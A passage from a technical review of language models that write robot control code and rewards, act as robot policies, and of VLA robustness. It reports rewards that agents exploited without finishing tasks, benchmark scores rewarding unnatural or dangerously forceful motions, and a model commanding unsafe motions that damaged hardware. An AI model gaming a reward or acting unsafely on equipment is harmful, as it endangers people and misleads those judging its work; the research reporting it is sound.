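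More recent trials had similar results, at least for walking. In *Hiking in the Wild*, a humanoid walked over several staircases and the flat ground between them for four minutes without falling or being helped. Simulators, despite their faults, can also be good filters. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) generated motions for a G1 from written descriptions and kept only those that passed a test in simulation. The real robot then performed 177 of them once each and never fell, which suggests a true fall rate of roughly 2% or less for such motions. The operator judged 21 of the performances unstable, either because the robot wobbled or because it didn't do what the description asked. Of the 19 motions that were supposed to leave the ground, 15 never did, but they all count as successes if the robot only has to stay upright.

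Runs in the underground challenge show only how a controller copes with the ground it happens to cross. Shi and colleagues tested a walking policy of the kind used in the challenge. Using an adversarial search described later, they found sequences of small disturbances that could make the robot fall on a flat floor.

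## Language models that write control code and rewards

People wrote most of the faulty rewards described so far, but language models can also write rewards or the control program itself. Any mistake a model makes in either is present before the robot starts to move.

### Programs built on supplied functions

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the direct approach, in which a language model writes the code that controls the robot. An engineer supplies perception functions, which return information such as an object's position, and motion functions, which perform actions such as picking up one object and placing it on another. The prompt lists these functions and gives a few sample instructions with the code for each. Given a new instruction, the model writes a short Python program that calls the functions. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, the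 system prompts the model again to write it. An automatic check rejects programs that contain imports or a few risky commands, and the robot runs those that pass.

"Put the red block to the left of the bowl" might become:

```python
target = position("bowl") + [-0.1, 0]
pick_and_place("red block", target)
```

The language model set the direction and the ten-centimetre distance, while the supplied functions find the bowl in the image and move the arm. If the x-axis points left, the program still runs but puts the block on the wrong side.

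In simulated table-top tests with unfamiliar instructions and objects, these programs succeeded in 80% of attempts at multi-step tasks and 62% of attempts at tasks that needed precise spatial arrangement. A policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations almost never succeeded at either. It did better than the programs on spatial tasks it had trained on, succeeding in 97% of attempts compared with their 89%. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could tell in advance whether a given program would be correct.

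Part of a language model's success at writing control code comes from the functions people wrote for it to call. If one function already stacks objects in a given order, the model has little left to do. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing the help in steps. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 attempts per task at each level. At the easiest level, the models had high-level functions and exact object positions from the simulator. The second level replaced the exact positions with real perception software. The third provided low-level functions, which outline an object in an image or compute joint angles, along with usage examples. The fourth removed the examples.

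Average success fell at every step. Programs written by seven of the researchers succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that in a single attempt with the low-level functions. (The people could debug their programs until they worked, so the contest wasn't quite even.)

Crashes explain only part of the decline, because many programs ran but did the wrong thing. Asked to put a red cube on a green one, a small model wrote a program that moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without first picking up the red one. The program also set the target 5 cm above the green cube's position, which is right only for 5 cm cubes, since the centres of two stacked cubes of height $h$ are $h$ apart. In another run, the grasp-finding function returned a point about 10 cm from the robot's base, when the cube was 70 cm away. After the attempt failed, the language model added a check for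 grasps too close to the base, which guards only against that error.

Fu and colleagues' system, CaP-Agent0, recovers much of the lost performance using only low-level functions. The model receives the results of running its program and can then write another. It also gets a library of nine helper functions and a written description of what changed in the scene. The written description worked better than raw camera images. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. This result somewhat overstates its ability, because the library came from successful programs for those same seven tasks.

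When the instructions in another benchmark were changed, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 14–18% of the time, while the VLA π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time. When the objects' positions were swapped instead, π0.5 did better than CaP-Agent0 on two of the three task sets. At these rates, neither system would be very useful in a kitchen, although the language models tested date from late 2025 or earlier.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

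Anthropic tried the same kind of programming on a physical robot. In the first round, *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little robotics experience formed two teams, one with Anthropic's model Claude and one without. Each team had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. At one point, the team with Claude ran valid code that told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot in time.

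In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands. Both human teams had completed four of the tasks. Those four took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 an average of under ten minutes across three trials.

The effect is large, but the work was narrow, and no task involved low-level control such as making the robot walk. The team without Claude still hadn't connected to its robot by lunch, so the comparison partly measures how quickly each team found the right interface.

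Opus 4.7 failed at the last step, bringing the ball back. Its program got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but controlled its direction poorly. Neither human team had managed to program this step, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did. The volunteers could do it with a handheld controller after some practice, because they watched where each nudge sent the ball and adjusted the next one. A program has to measure and correct in the same way, quickly, or contain a good model of how a beach ball rolls. Fu and colleagues likewise describe generated programs as brittle at insertion and pouring, which need continuous feedback.

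### Writing the reward instead

When nobody can write down the motion, a language model can write a reward function, and deep RL can use it to learn the motion. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the language model receives the simulator's source code and a task description, and writes 16 reward functions. Deep RL trains a policy with each one, and a separate score, supplied by people, measures how well each policy does the task. The language model then receives the best reward function, with a record of how the score and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. The cycle runs five times. With five restarts per task, this takes up to 400 training runs.

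In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object. An early version of the reward added the distance $d$ between the fingertips and the object, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. A later version used $e^{-10d}$ instead, which is largest at contact. The summary makes this kind of repair possible because it shows when a term stays flat or moves the wrong way.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But people still had to write the score used to select the best rewards, so the problem of specifying the task moved from the reward to the score.

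The score was also a poor predictor of performance on hardware. A policy can often raise its score in simulation by overworking the motors, so selecting by score favours rewards that don't penalise torque. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) therefore instructs the language model to include reward terms for smooth and stable motion. It also uses the language model to design the domain randomisation. The system first tests the trained policy by changing one physics parameter at a time and recording the range in which the policy still works. The language model then chooses which parameters to vary, and how far, within those ranges.

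On a physical Unitree Go1, the resulting policies walked 34% faster than one trained with a human-designed set-up. On a robot hand, the best policy turned a cube nearly four times as often as the human-designed one. The researchers identified the best policy by running them all on hardware, because each had trained under different physics and simulation couldn't rank them. They reported the average as well. Changing one parameter at a time also doesn't reveal bad combinations, such as a slippery floor with weak motors.

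### Crashes and wrong rewards

A crash stops the program and usually points to the faulty line, so a language model can fix it within seconds without human help. If the reward is wrong, training still runs as usual and the total reward goes up. To find the fault, someone has to finish the training run and then check the behaviour against another measure of success.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, describes a run of Eureka in which the language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight passed the check for coding errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

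Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked for patterns in such failures, mostly in small grid worlds where an agent has to find a key or reach a goal. They found two common faults: some rewards gave a small bonus repeatedly, so the agent could collect it without finishing the task, and others used the simulator's interface incorrectly. In one world, the agent succeeded 38% of the time with a generated reward and 64% without one. Their automatic alarm for the first fault goes off when the reward is high but the success rate is low, so it misfired on running and hopping tasks, which have no clear success criterion.

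Besides a reward, a learning problem needs a definition of what the policy observes, what it can do and when an episode ends. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models write the whole problem, formally called a Markov decision process (MDP), from a description in plain language. Each system made ten independent attempts at each of five simulated tasks. A policy passed if it met the task's criteria in at least 16 of 20 test episodes. The table shows how many of the ten attempts produced code that ran and how many produced a policy that passed.

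| Task | GPT-5.2 with error logs | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.2) | ARPG (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 |
| Four-legged walking | 3 / 1 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 4 | 9 / 9 |
| Humanoid walking | 3 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 7 / 4 |
| Reach a target | 6 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 9 |
| Lift an object | 9 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 9 / 4 |

Without error messages, GPT-5.2 never produced code that ran, as the first column shows. With them, its code ran in 21 of 40 attempts at the four harder tasks, but only one of those attempts led to a policy that passed. Claude Code's code ran in 37 of 40 attempts, three of which led to policies that passed.

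Many of the failed designs had parts that made sense separately but not together. In some designs for the four-legged robot, the policy observed velocity relative to the robot's body, while the reward was for progress in a fixed direction in the world. If the code computes progress from the body-relative velocity, a robot that has turned sideways still earns full reward for walking off course. One humanoid design multiplied the reward for speed by two factors between 0 and 1, one for staying upright and one for facing forward. Early in training, a policy that scores 0.3 on each gets only 9% of the speed reward, which does little to encourage a first step. Another design penalised the humanoid for crouching and ended the attempt if it crouched slightly further or touched anything firmly with a part other than its feet, so it had little chance to practise recovering.

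ARPG, the researchers' own system, writes the parts in a fixed order so that the reward can refer only to quantities already defined. It checks each part before writing the next. When the researchers had it write the parts in parallel, the code for reaching and lifting still ran in 19 of 20 attempts, but no policy passed.

Each cell in the table covers only ten attempts, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. Nine passes against none for four-legged walking is a clear difference, but a gap as large as four against Codex's one for the humanoid would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two were equally good. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

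### When the success measure is wrong as well

Everything so far assumes a trustworthy measure of success. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated trained policies from videos. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether RL had just found strange solutions, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. These scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was at fault.

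Another policy, which had to scratch a patient's itching arm, scored well even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Video doesn't show force, and the raters' judgements of whether the task was done matched the benchmark's scores much less closely on these care tasks (a correlation of 0.36) than on ordinary arm tasks (0.78). Some methods judge success by showing images to a vision-language model, which would presumably have the same trouble unless it also received the force readings.

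People can correct some of this in words. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with written human comments on a running humanoid. The resulting humanoid ran more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### Is this learning from failure?

None of these reward-writing loops change the language model's weights. Each round passes only text to the next, namely an earlier reward and a description of how training went. It seems fair to call this learning from failure if the description makes the next reward better than a fresh guess would be. Eureka is an odd example, though, because it describes only the best of the 16 rewards and discards the other 15.

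Fresh guesses can also go a long way. If each reward works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one of $n = 16$ samples succeeds is 81%. A loop that tries 80 rewards and keeps the best will therefore improve over time even if the feedback has no effect on what the language model writes.

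The first control draws the same number of rewards independently, uses the same amount of training and keeps the best. A second gives the model the same general advice about common mistakes, but no results. A third feeds back the score without the detailed statistics, and a fourth feeds back statistics from an unrelated run. The final policies then need testing on new random seeds, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones.

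*Eureka* reports two such tests. Drawing 32 rewards at once did worse than drawing two rounds of 16, and cutting the feedback summary down to the score lowered average performance by 28.6%. These results are decent evidence that the feedback helped, at least over two rounds. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) had a language model design both observations and rewards. Thirty independent designs averaged 21.5% success on a simulated Go1 and 10.9% on a robot arm. A search with feedback and selection found designs that reached 55% and 67%, and even the best of the thirty fell far short of that. This comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of selection, and it is fair only if the search tried a similar number of designs.

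In the strictest test, Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain from refinement came from advice that could have gone into the first prompt. Their refinement method raised success in one grid world from 2.3% without any added reward to 97.6%. But when the one-shot prompt contained the same interface description and list of common mistakes, none of six comparisons (three language models on two tasks) showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Drawing four rewards independently, with the same training budget, was also competitive with refinement.

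These results don't necessarily conflict. In Wang's grid world, about 96% of the variation in success came from which reward the language model wrote, and very little came from the training seed, so sampling another reward works well. If only one reward in a thousand were good, thirty samples would have about a 3% chance of including a good one, and it would make more sense to improve a partly successful reward. Robot tasks are probably closer to this second case, but even there, later revisions help less. In the reward-design benchmark, later rounds mostly adjusted the weights on existing terms, and most of the 30 design choices tested had no clear benefit. The few that did included summarizing the feedback and keeping a memory of the last four rounds.

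Revision can also introduce faults. Je-Gal and colleagues audited 60 corrections that ARPG made to its humanoid designs before any training. The corrections fixed 130 of 204 faults but added 30 new ones.

A system can also learn from failure by changing the weights of the model that writes the code. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model with RL on the outcomes of its own robot programs in simulation, which made failing programs less likely. Before training, the model had tried to stack a cube without picking it up. Afterward, its code grasped the cube first and computed the height from the cubes' measured sizes. On a physical arm, its programs stacked the cubes in 19 of 25 attempts, up from 3 before training. A human expert's program succeeded in 21.

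## Language models that choose a robot's motions directly

A language model can choose each of the robot's motions during the attempt, instead of writing a program or a reward. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* calls this "LLM as policy" and requires that the model's weights stay fixed and that no learned policy be between the model and the robot.

### One motion per call

The main tests used a simulated pair of arms at a table. Each attempt starts with a text description of the robot and the task. At every call, the model receives three camera images, one from above the table and one from each wrist. It also receives the position, tilt and gripper opening of both arms, their joint angles, and the number of simulator steps left. It replies with one request, such as a new height for the right gripper, and a short explanation. Any value the request doesn't mention stays the same.

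Fixed software checks each target the model requests. If the target is out of range or unreachable, the arm stays still and the model has to choose another. Otherwise the software computes the joint angles, plans a path and sends the arm 25 commands a second to follow it. The next observation includes the error, for instance that the left gripper stopped 20 mm from its target. An attempt ends when the task succeeds, the model gives up, or the attempt reaches its limit of 100 calls or its limit on simulator steps.

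The model has to infer everything else from flat images. It gets no depth measurements or object coordinates, and it has no ready-made function for grasping or placing. Images disappear from its context after two turns, but the text of earlier turns, including its own notes, remains.

### What the ranking is made of

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks in five groups. Generalization tasks vary the lighting, background, clutter and objects in half of the attempts. Memory tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier. Open tasks combine familiar skills in ways that the training data doesn't contain. The other two groups test precision and long sequences of steps. Each task gets 50 attempts, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the five group scores.

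GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 22.48%, succeeding in 472 of 2,100 attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88% with the same interface and the same fixed software, so the software doesn't explain Astra's higher score. The table compares both with DM0.5, the best of the 40 public policies.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
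| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

Astra ranked first because of the Open tasks, for which Chen and colleagues deliberately supplied no demonstrations. They supplied 100 demonstrations for each of 34 other tasks, about 20 hours in total. No public policy reached 5% on the Open tasks. On the other four groups alone, DM0.5 would lead Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%, though Astra had no demonstrations for any task. Those four groups matter more to a factory that can record 100 demonstrations of its one job, while the Open tasks matter more to someone who wants a robot to follow a new instruction right away.

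The language models also had the advantage of task recipes, taken from the benchmark's documentation, which describe each task and its scoring. The recipe for picking up an object, for example, includes the requirement that the object rise at least 10 cm. The public policies never received the recipes, and nobody reran those policies with them. The recipes could account for some of Astra's three-point lead, though they aren't enough for success, since GPT-5.5 had the same ones.

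Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at push_T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into place, while the best public policy managed 0.7%. It also did better at arranging the largest number (60% against 4.7%) and solving an equation with objects (40% against 0%). Astra never succeeded at insert_tubes, which involves narrow holes, while the best public policy succeeded 59.3% of the time. On build_tower, Astra scored 2% and the best public policy 78.7%. In a task based on the game mahjong, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while the best policy succeeded 90% of the time.

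Good task understanding combined with poor motion control doesn't quite explain push_T, because pushing a block involves contact throughout. Pushing is probably easier than inserting a tube because a bad push is visible and can be corrected with the next one.

### On physical robots

The researchers also began RoboDojo's official hardware tests but halted them after Astra repeatedly commanded physically unreasonable or unsafe motions. Some of these motions damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

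The researchers kept 33 trials on 12 tasks. One trial, which involved stacking bowls, was a full success, four earned partial credit, and 28 scored zero. These trials are a selected sample from around the time of the halt, so one in 33 isn't an estimate of Astra's success rate on hardware. Astra seemed to the researchers to interpret the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

Their data can't establish why. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists three common reasons for doubting that language models could fully control a robot: poor spatial judgement, slow responses, and weak understanding of physics. Other experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

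### Finding things in space

Berman and colleagues tested an earlier generation of language models at several levels of abstraction. At the lowest level, a model sets joint forces directly. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up, even by writing or training a controller. At the highest level, a model steers a pretrained walking policy with speed commands, and several models completed simple navigation tasks this way.

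The robot arm tests used 40 kitchen-style tasks from a simulated benchmark called LIBERO. The models moved the gripper directly, much as Astra did, and completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts. They reached and touched the right object far more often than they finished the task. Every model succeeded more often when a VLA proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it, but each pair still did worse than the VLA alone. The strongest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, overrode good proposals too often.

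Much of the models' trouble was spatial. One tool let the model move a red cross to any point on the gripper camera's image and learn what object was there and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. A colour-coded depth map of the whole image made little difference, though it contains much the same information. The models apparently needed the distance to one point they had chosen, and couldn't get it from a picture.

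The same weakness appeared on a physical robot dog whose camera image had a crosshair drawn at its centre. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, classed it as out of the way because it was left of the crosshair, and steered the dog into it. The dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres before someone stopped it.

*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model check a position before the arm moves. Depth cameras build a three-dimensional picture of the scene. The model places a virtual gripper in it, views the result from any angle and adjusts the position. The real gripper moves only when the model confirms. For comparison, the same models received the same views but had to send each target straight to the arm. Each figure below covers 60 simulated attempts, ten at each of six tasks.

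| Model | Direct commands | Virtual gripper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 100% |

The first four models scored 32 to 62 percentage points higher when they could see and correct a target. Without that step, they chose roughly the right action but in the wrong place. Astra scored almost as well without it.

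The simplest way to remove the spatial problem is to give the model the exact coordinates. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) did this in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* with a system called FAEA, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 84.9% of 120 LIBERO tasks. Coordinates account for only part of the gap between this result and 5.5% on the same benchmark, because FAEA works more like the code-writing systems than like LLM as policy. The model writes a script for a whole attempt, runs it in the simulator, receives a success or failure result, and writes another script if the first failed. A task counts as solved once a script reaches the goal, which took between two and ten tries on average, depending on the group of tasks. With a limit of ten tries, FAEA solved 70.6% of the tasks.

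Retries alone can raise a success rate considerably. By the formula given earlier, a model that succeeded on 5.5% of independent attempts at every task would solve about 43% of the tasks within ten tries. Real surroundings don't reset after a failure such as a dropped plate, so we can infer little from FAEA's result about how a robot would do on its first try. The result is more relevant to generating practice data in simulation, a use that Tsui and colleagues suggest.

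Much of the remaining spread in results comes from the choice of task. Astra scored 93.3% with direct commands on the six tasks of Hu and colleagues and 22.5% on RoboDojo. Hu and colleagues' set-up provided depth data, used one arm instead of two, and allowed at least an hour per attempt. Their tasks were also generally easier, and included turning a stove knob and putting a bowl on a plate. On an easy RoboDojo task, which only required picking up a named object, Astra succeeded in 42 of 50 attempts.

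### Slow responses

Language models are far too slow to balance a legged robot in real time, but delay probably doesn't explain most of Astra's failures with the arms on RoboDojo. Simulated time there appears to pass only while the arms move, so the simulation waits while the model computes.

Even when computing time isn't counted, delay still affects control because the model can't change a motion once it starts. Astra missed a moving object on a conveyor belt, apparently for this reason. In separate trials on physical robots, it sometimes described the right correction too late to make it.

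Language models can direct a fast motion if they can plan it beforehand. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) connected Astra to real arms, and it threw an object into a target area in 9 of 10 trials. The model can work out the swing and the moment of release before the throw begins. Catching the object would require reacting to it as it moves, which is why Hu and colleagues rule out such tasks for their own system.

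In this set-up, the model can measure depth with a wrist camera and write small programs during the attempt, for example to fit a surface or compute a grasp. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task set-ups, with five to ten trials each. The main drawback was time, with successful trials averaging between 11 and 51 minutes. In one assembly run of 48.6 minutes, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and the robot's movements 24%.

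Better engineering removes some of these problems. A later version let the model submit several steps at once and returned control to it if a measurement failed or the arm ended up in the wrong place. The average time to fit eight parts into four pairs fell from 37.2 minutes to 7.6, and all five trials succeeded.

A program written in advance runs faster, but it failed far more often in these tests. Jia and colleagues compared their system, Astra, with ASPIRE, which uses the same language model to write and refine a program, then runs it without further changes. For the four-pair assembly, ASPIRE's program succeeded in 20 of 25 simulated runs but in none of 10 on the real arm. Astra, which chooses its motions during the task based on what it observes, succeeded in 8 of 10 on the real arm.

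### Contact and collision

Language models can fail at precise tasks even with exact coordinates, so poor vision isn't their only problem. FAEA had the exact position of every object but didn't get a peg into a hole in any of five random scenes. A small policy trained on 100 demonstrations, also with exact positions, succeeded 38% of the time. Tsui and colleagues found that the model correctly identified what had to go where but couldn't align the parts precisely enough using separate commands.

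On RoboDojo, one recorded attempt at build_tower ended when Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Astra seems not to have accounted for the arm's path, which it doesn't control directly. The model specifies only where a motion ends, and a planner fills in the rest without guaranteeing that the arm avoids collisions. To protect the tower, the model would have to predict the path and add a detour. A person using the same interface might make the same mistake.

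Results on real arms suggest that language models have some physical judgement. With depth data, more time and its own measuring programs, Astra built a six-block tower in 9 of 10 trials. The assembly parts had as little as 0.73 mm of clearance on each side. In one run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The model picked it up again at a 15° tilt, set it upright, then gradually lowered a pin into it, checking the alignment with new images along the way.

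The same model appears very bad at insertion in one study and quite good at it in another. The studies used different parts and sensors and allowed different amounts of time, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Based on the pattern, my best guess is frequent checking near the moment of contact.

The model that made successful insertions could stop, look and make small adjustments, while FAEA's scripts had to get the whole attempt right in one go.

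### Learning within an attempt

Because the weights stay fixed, such a model can learn only from what is in its context. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* first tested this with demonstrations. For each of 340 pairs of a task and a starting layout, Astra received one worked example of the same task in a different layout, either as images with gripper positions or as a written description. It succeeded on 17.9% of the pairs with images and 12.9% with text, compared with 22.9% without an example.

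In paired comparisons, the image examples turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. If an example were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the drop with images might be due to chance. The text examples helped in 18 cases and hurt in 52, a split that chance would almost never produce. On the 15 tasks where Astra had failed every time, images led to 2 successes in 150 attempts and text to none.

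Astra may not have needed an example to interpret the tasks, so the example only added positions that were wrong for the new layout, though the experiment can't confirm this. Written help doesn't always lower the success rate. When Hu and colleagues wrote out example positions and explained how they would do each task, success rose from 62% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68% to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 50 attempts per condition, both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

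The second test interfered with the robot or its cameras without explaining the change to Astra. Astra tried to pick up a named object in eight layouts, once per layout in each condition.

| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Directions of all axes reversed | 4 |
| Right wrist camera only | 3 |
| Every motion off by about 10 cm at random | 3 |

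The researchers chose these eight layouts because Astra had solved them, so the score in the first row had to be 8 out of 8. Astra's usual success rate on this task is 84%, so 6 out of 8 is about what we would expect. The drop to 3 out of 8 is probably not due to chance.

The notes from individual attempts are more informative than the counts. With the axes reversed, Astra moved the gripper, saw the near edge of the table where it had expected the scissors, and noted that it had forward and back the wrong way round. It then picked up the scissors on its nineteenth call. The permitted range of coordinates in its instructions had also changed sign, which may have been a clue. This is evidence that Astra corrected its mistake during the attempt, but without a run in which it can't see its earlier turns, it isn't clear whether it learned a new rule or only reacted to each new image.

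In their arm tests, Berman and colleagues removed the turns between the first ten and the latest six or twelve. Only one model got significantly worse. For those models at least, most of the correcting relied on the last few steps.

The model loses anything it learns this way when the attempt ends, unless it writes it down. Jia and colleagues had Astra save notes and programs after each run. Building a block pyramid took 18% less time with the fifth version of these notes than with the first. Giving Astra's notes to the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra also raised its success rate on an assembly task. Unlike the RoboDojo demonstrations, these notes contained settings and corrections that had worked through the same interface.

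### Rapid progress and unsafe motions

Isola wrote in September 2026 that the old objections were "starting to melt away", and the evidence for fast progress is strong. On RoboDojo, replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra and changing nothing else made the success rate about 25 times as high. In tests by Hu and colleagues using direct commands, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 25% of the time and Astra 93%. The gains also carry over to hardware in some settings. With the virtual gripper, Astra completed 24 of 25 trials on a mobile robot, including folding a towel and pulling a lamp chain.

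The halted tests matter as much as the scores, but leaderboards don't record them. An arm that stops short of a block gets the same zero as one that drives its gripper into the table. Even the first-place entry on RoboDojo fails more than three attempts in four. The high scores on real arms come from a few trials on slow tasks that suit the method, and they don't make up for the damage, since the same model was in control in both cases.

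These two readings concern different questions. General models are quickly getting better at completing tasks, but we can infer little from that about how harmless their failures are. Measuring harm would require collision counts and contact-force records from all attempts, including failed ones. Until those data exist, the recommendation in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* to use independent safety checks and stopping mechanisms, rather than rely on the model's judgement alone, seems right.

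Speed and cost may lead designers to use mixed systems anyway. *Next-Manip* (2026) uses a small classifier to choose, moment by moment, whether a fast learned policy or a slow reasoning model controls the arm. The slow model can also serve as a teacher. Jia and colleagues trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6, on 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra. On a benchmark of tasks outside that training data, Qwen3.6's success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. Because it has now been trained specifically for robot control, it is somewhat closer to a VLA than a general model is.

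## Vision-language-action models under changed conditions and in long tasks

VLAs run much faster than general language models, but they work best in situations that resemble their demonstrations.

### One chunk at a time

At each query, a VLA predicts a chunk of future actions, and the robot executes some of them before the next query. Each action usually specifies how the gripper should move and rotate, and whether it should open or close (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*).

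No single number of actions between observations is right in general. In *PermVLA* (2026), executing 16 actions instead of 8 made almost no difference to one version of a model and made another worse.

Acting on outdated information can greatly reduce a model's success rate if it wasn't trained with such information. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, let the large vision-language part of a model update only every two seconds while a smaller part kept producing actions. The success rate on a set of simulated tasks was 61.4%, compared with 97.5% for a model trained and run at the same update rate. After training with outdated information, the model reached 95.5% with the same two-second interval, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between training and use.

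Many VLAs also have no memory. *TaskAnchor* (2026) points out that a model that sees only the present image can confuse two stages of a task that look alike. For example, a half-open drawer looks the same whether the robot should be opening it or closing it. *ChainVLA* (2026) passes a record of progress from one query to the next, along with the unexecuted end of the previous chunk. It succeeded on 62.8% of attempts at a set of long tasks, and on 3.0% without the progress record.

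### How small errors grow

People who record demonstrations are usually good at the task, so their recordings mostly show successes, such as a gripper closing around a cup, and rarely show what to do after the gripper knocks the cup over. A policy trained on these recordings therefore has few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an attempt lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the policy picks a different action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost (so lower is better here), then

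$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The surprising part is the square. If every mistake cost one step, the extra cost would be only $T\varepsilon$.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for it. The chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the policy is lost from then on and pays the full cost for all $T-t+1$ remaining steps, so the expected extra cost is

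$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With one mistake per thousand steps, an attempt of 100 steps loses about 4.9 steps on average. An attempt of 200 steps loses about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

This is an upper limit, and many tasks are more forgiving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show the quadratic growth, but they also give conditions under which the growth is linear. The error rate $\varepsilon$ has to hold in the states that the policy itself reaches, and the expert has to be able to recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$. The total extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. For a block pushed slightly off course, $u$ is small. For a dropped egg, $u$ is the whole rest of the task, and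 the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. (Human corrections, which a later section covers, are a way to get training data from the states that the policy itself reaches.)

The bound doesn't predict a VLA's success rate, because a VLA's continuous actions never match the demonstrator's exactly, and there is no general rule for how large a difference counts as a mistake. The mechanism behind the bound still applies, however. A low error on recorded demonstrations is weak evidence of how a VLA will perform in states that the recordings don't contain, and longer tasks give the robot more chances to reach such states.

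### Moving the camera, the arm and the objects

A policy can also face unfamiliar conditions before it makes any mistake. The usual benchmark, LIBERO, hardly tests this, because its test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes in where the objects start (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, *LIBERO-PRO*, 2025). Good VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, changing one of seven factors in each. The table gives five models' success rates on the original tasks, on the variants for each of four factors, and on all the variants together. OpenVLA is an early open VLA, OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of it, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

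| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
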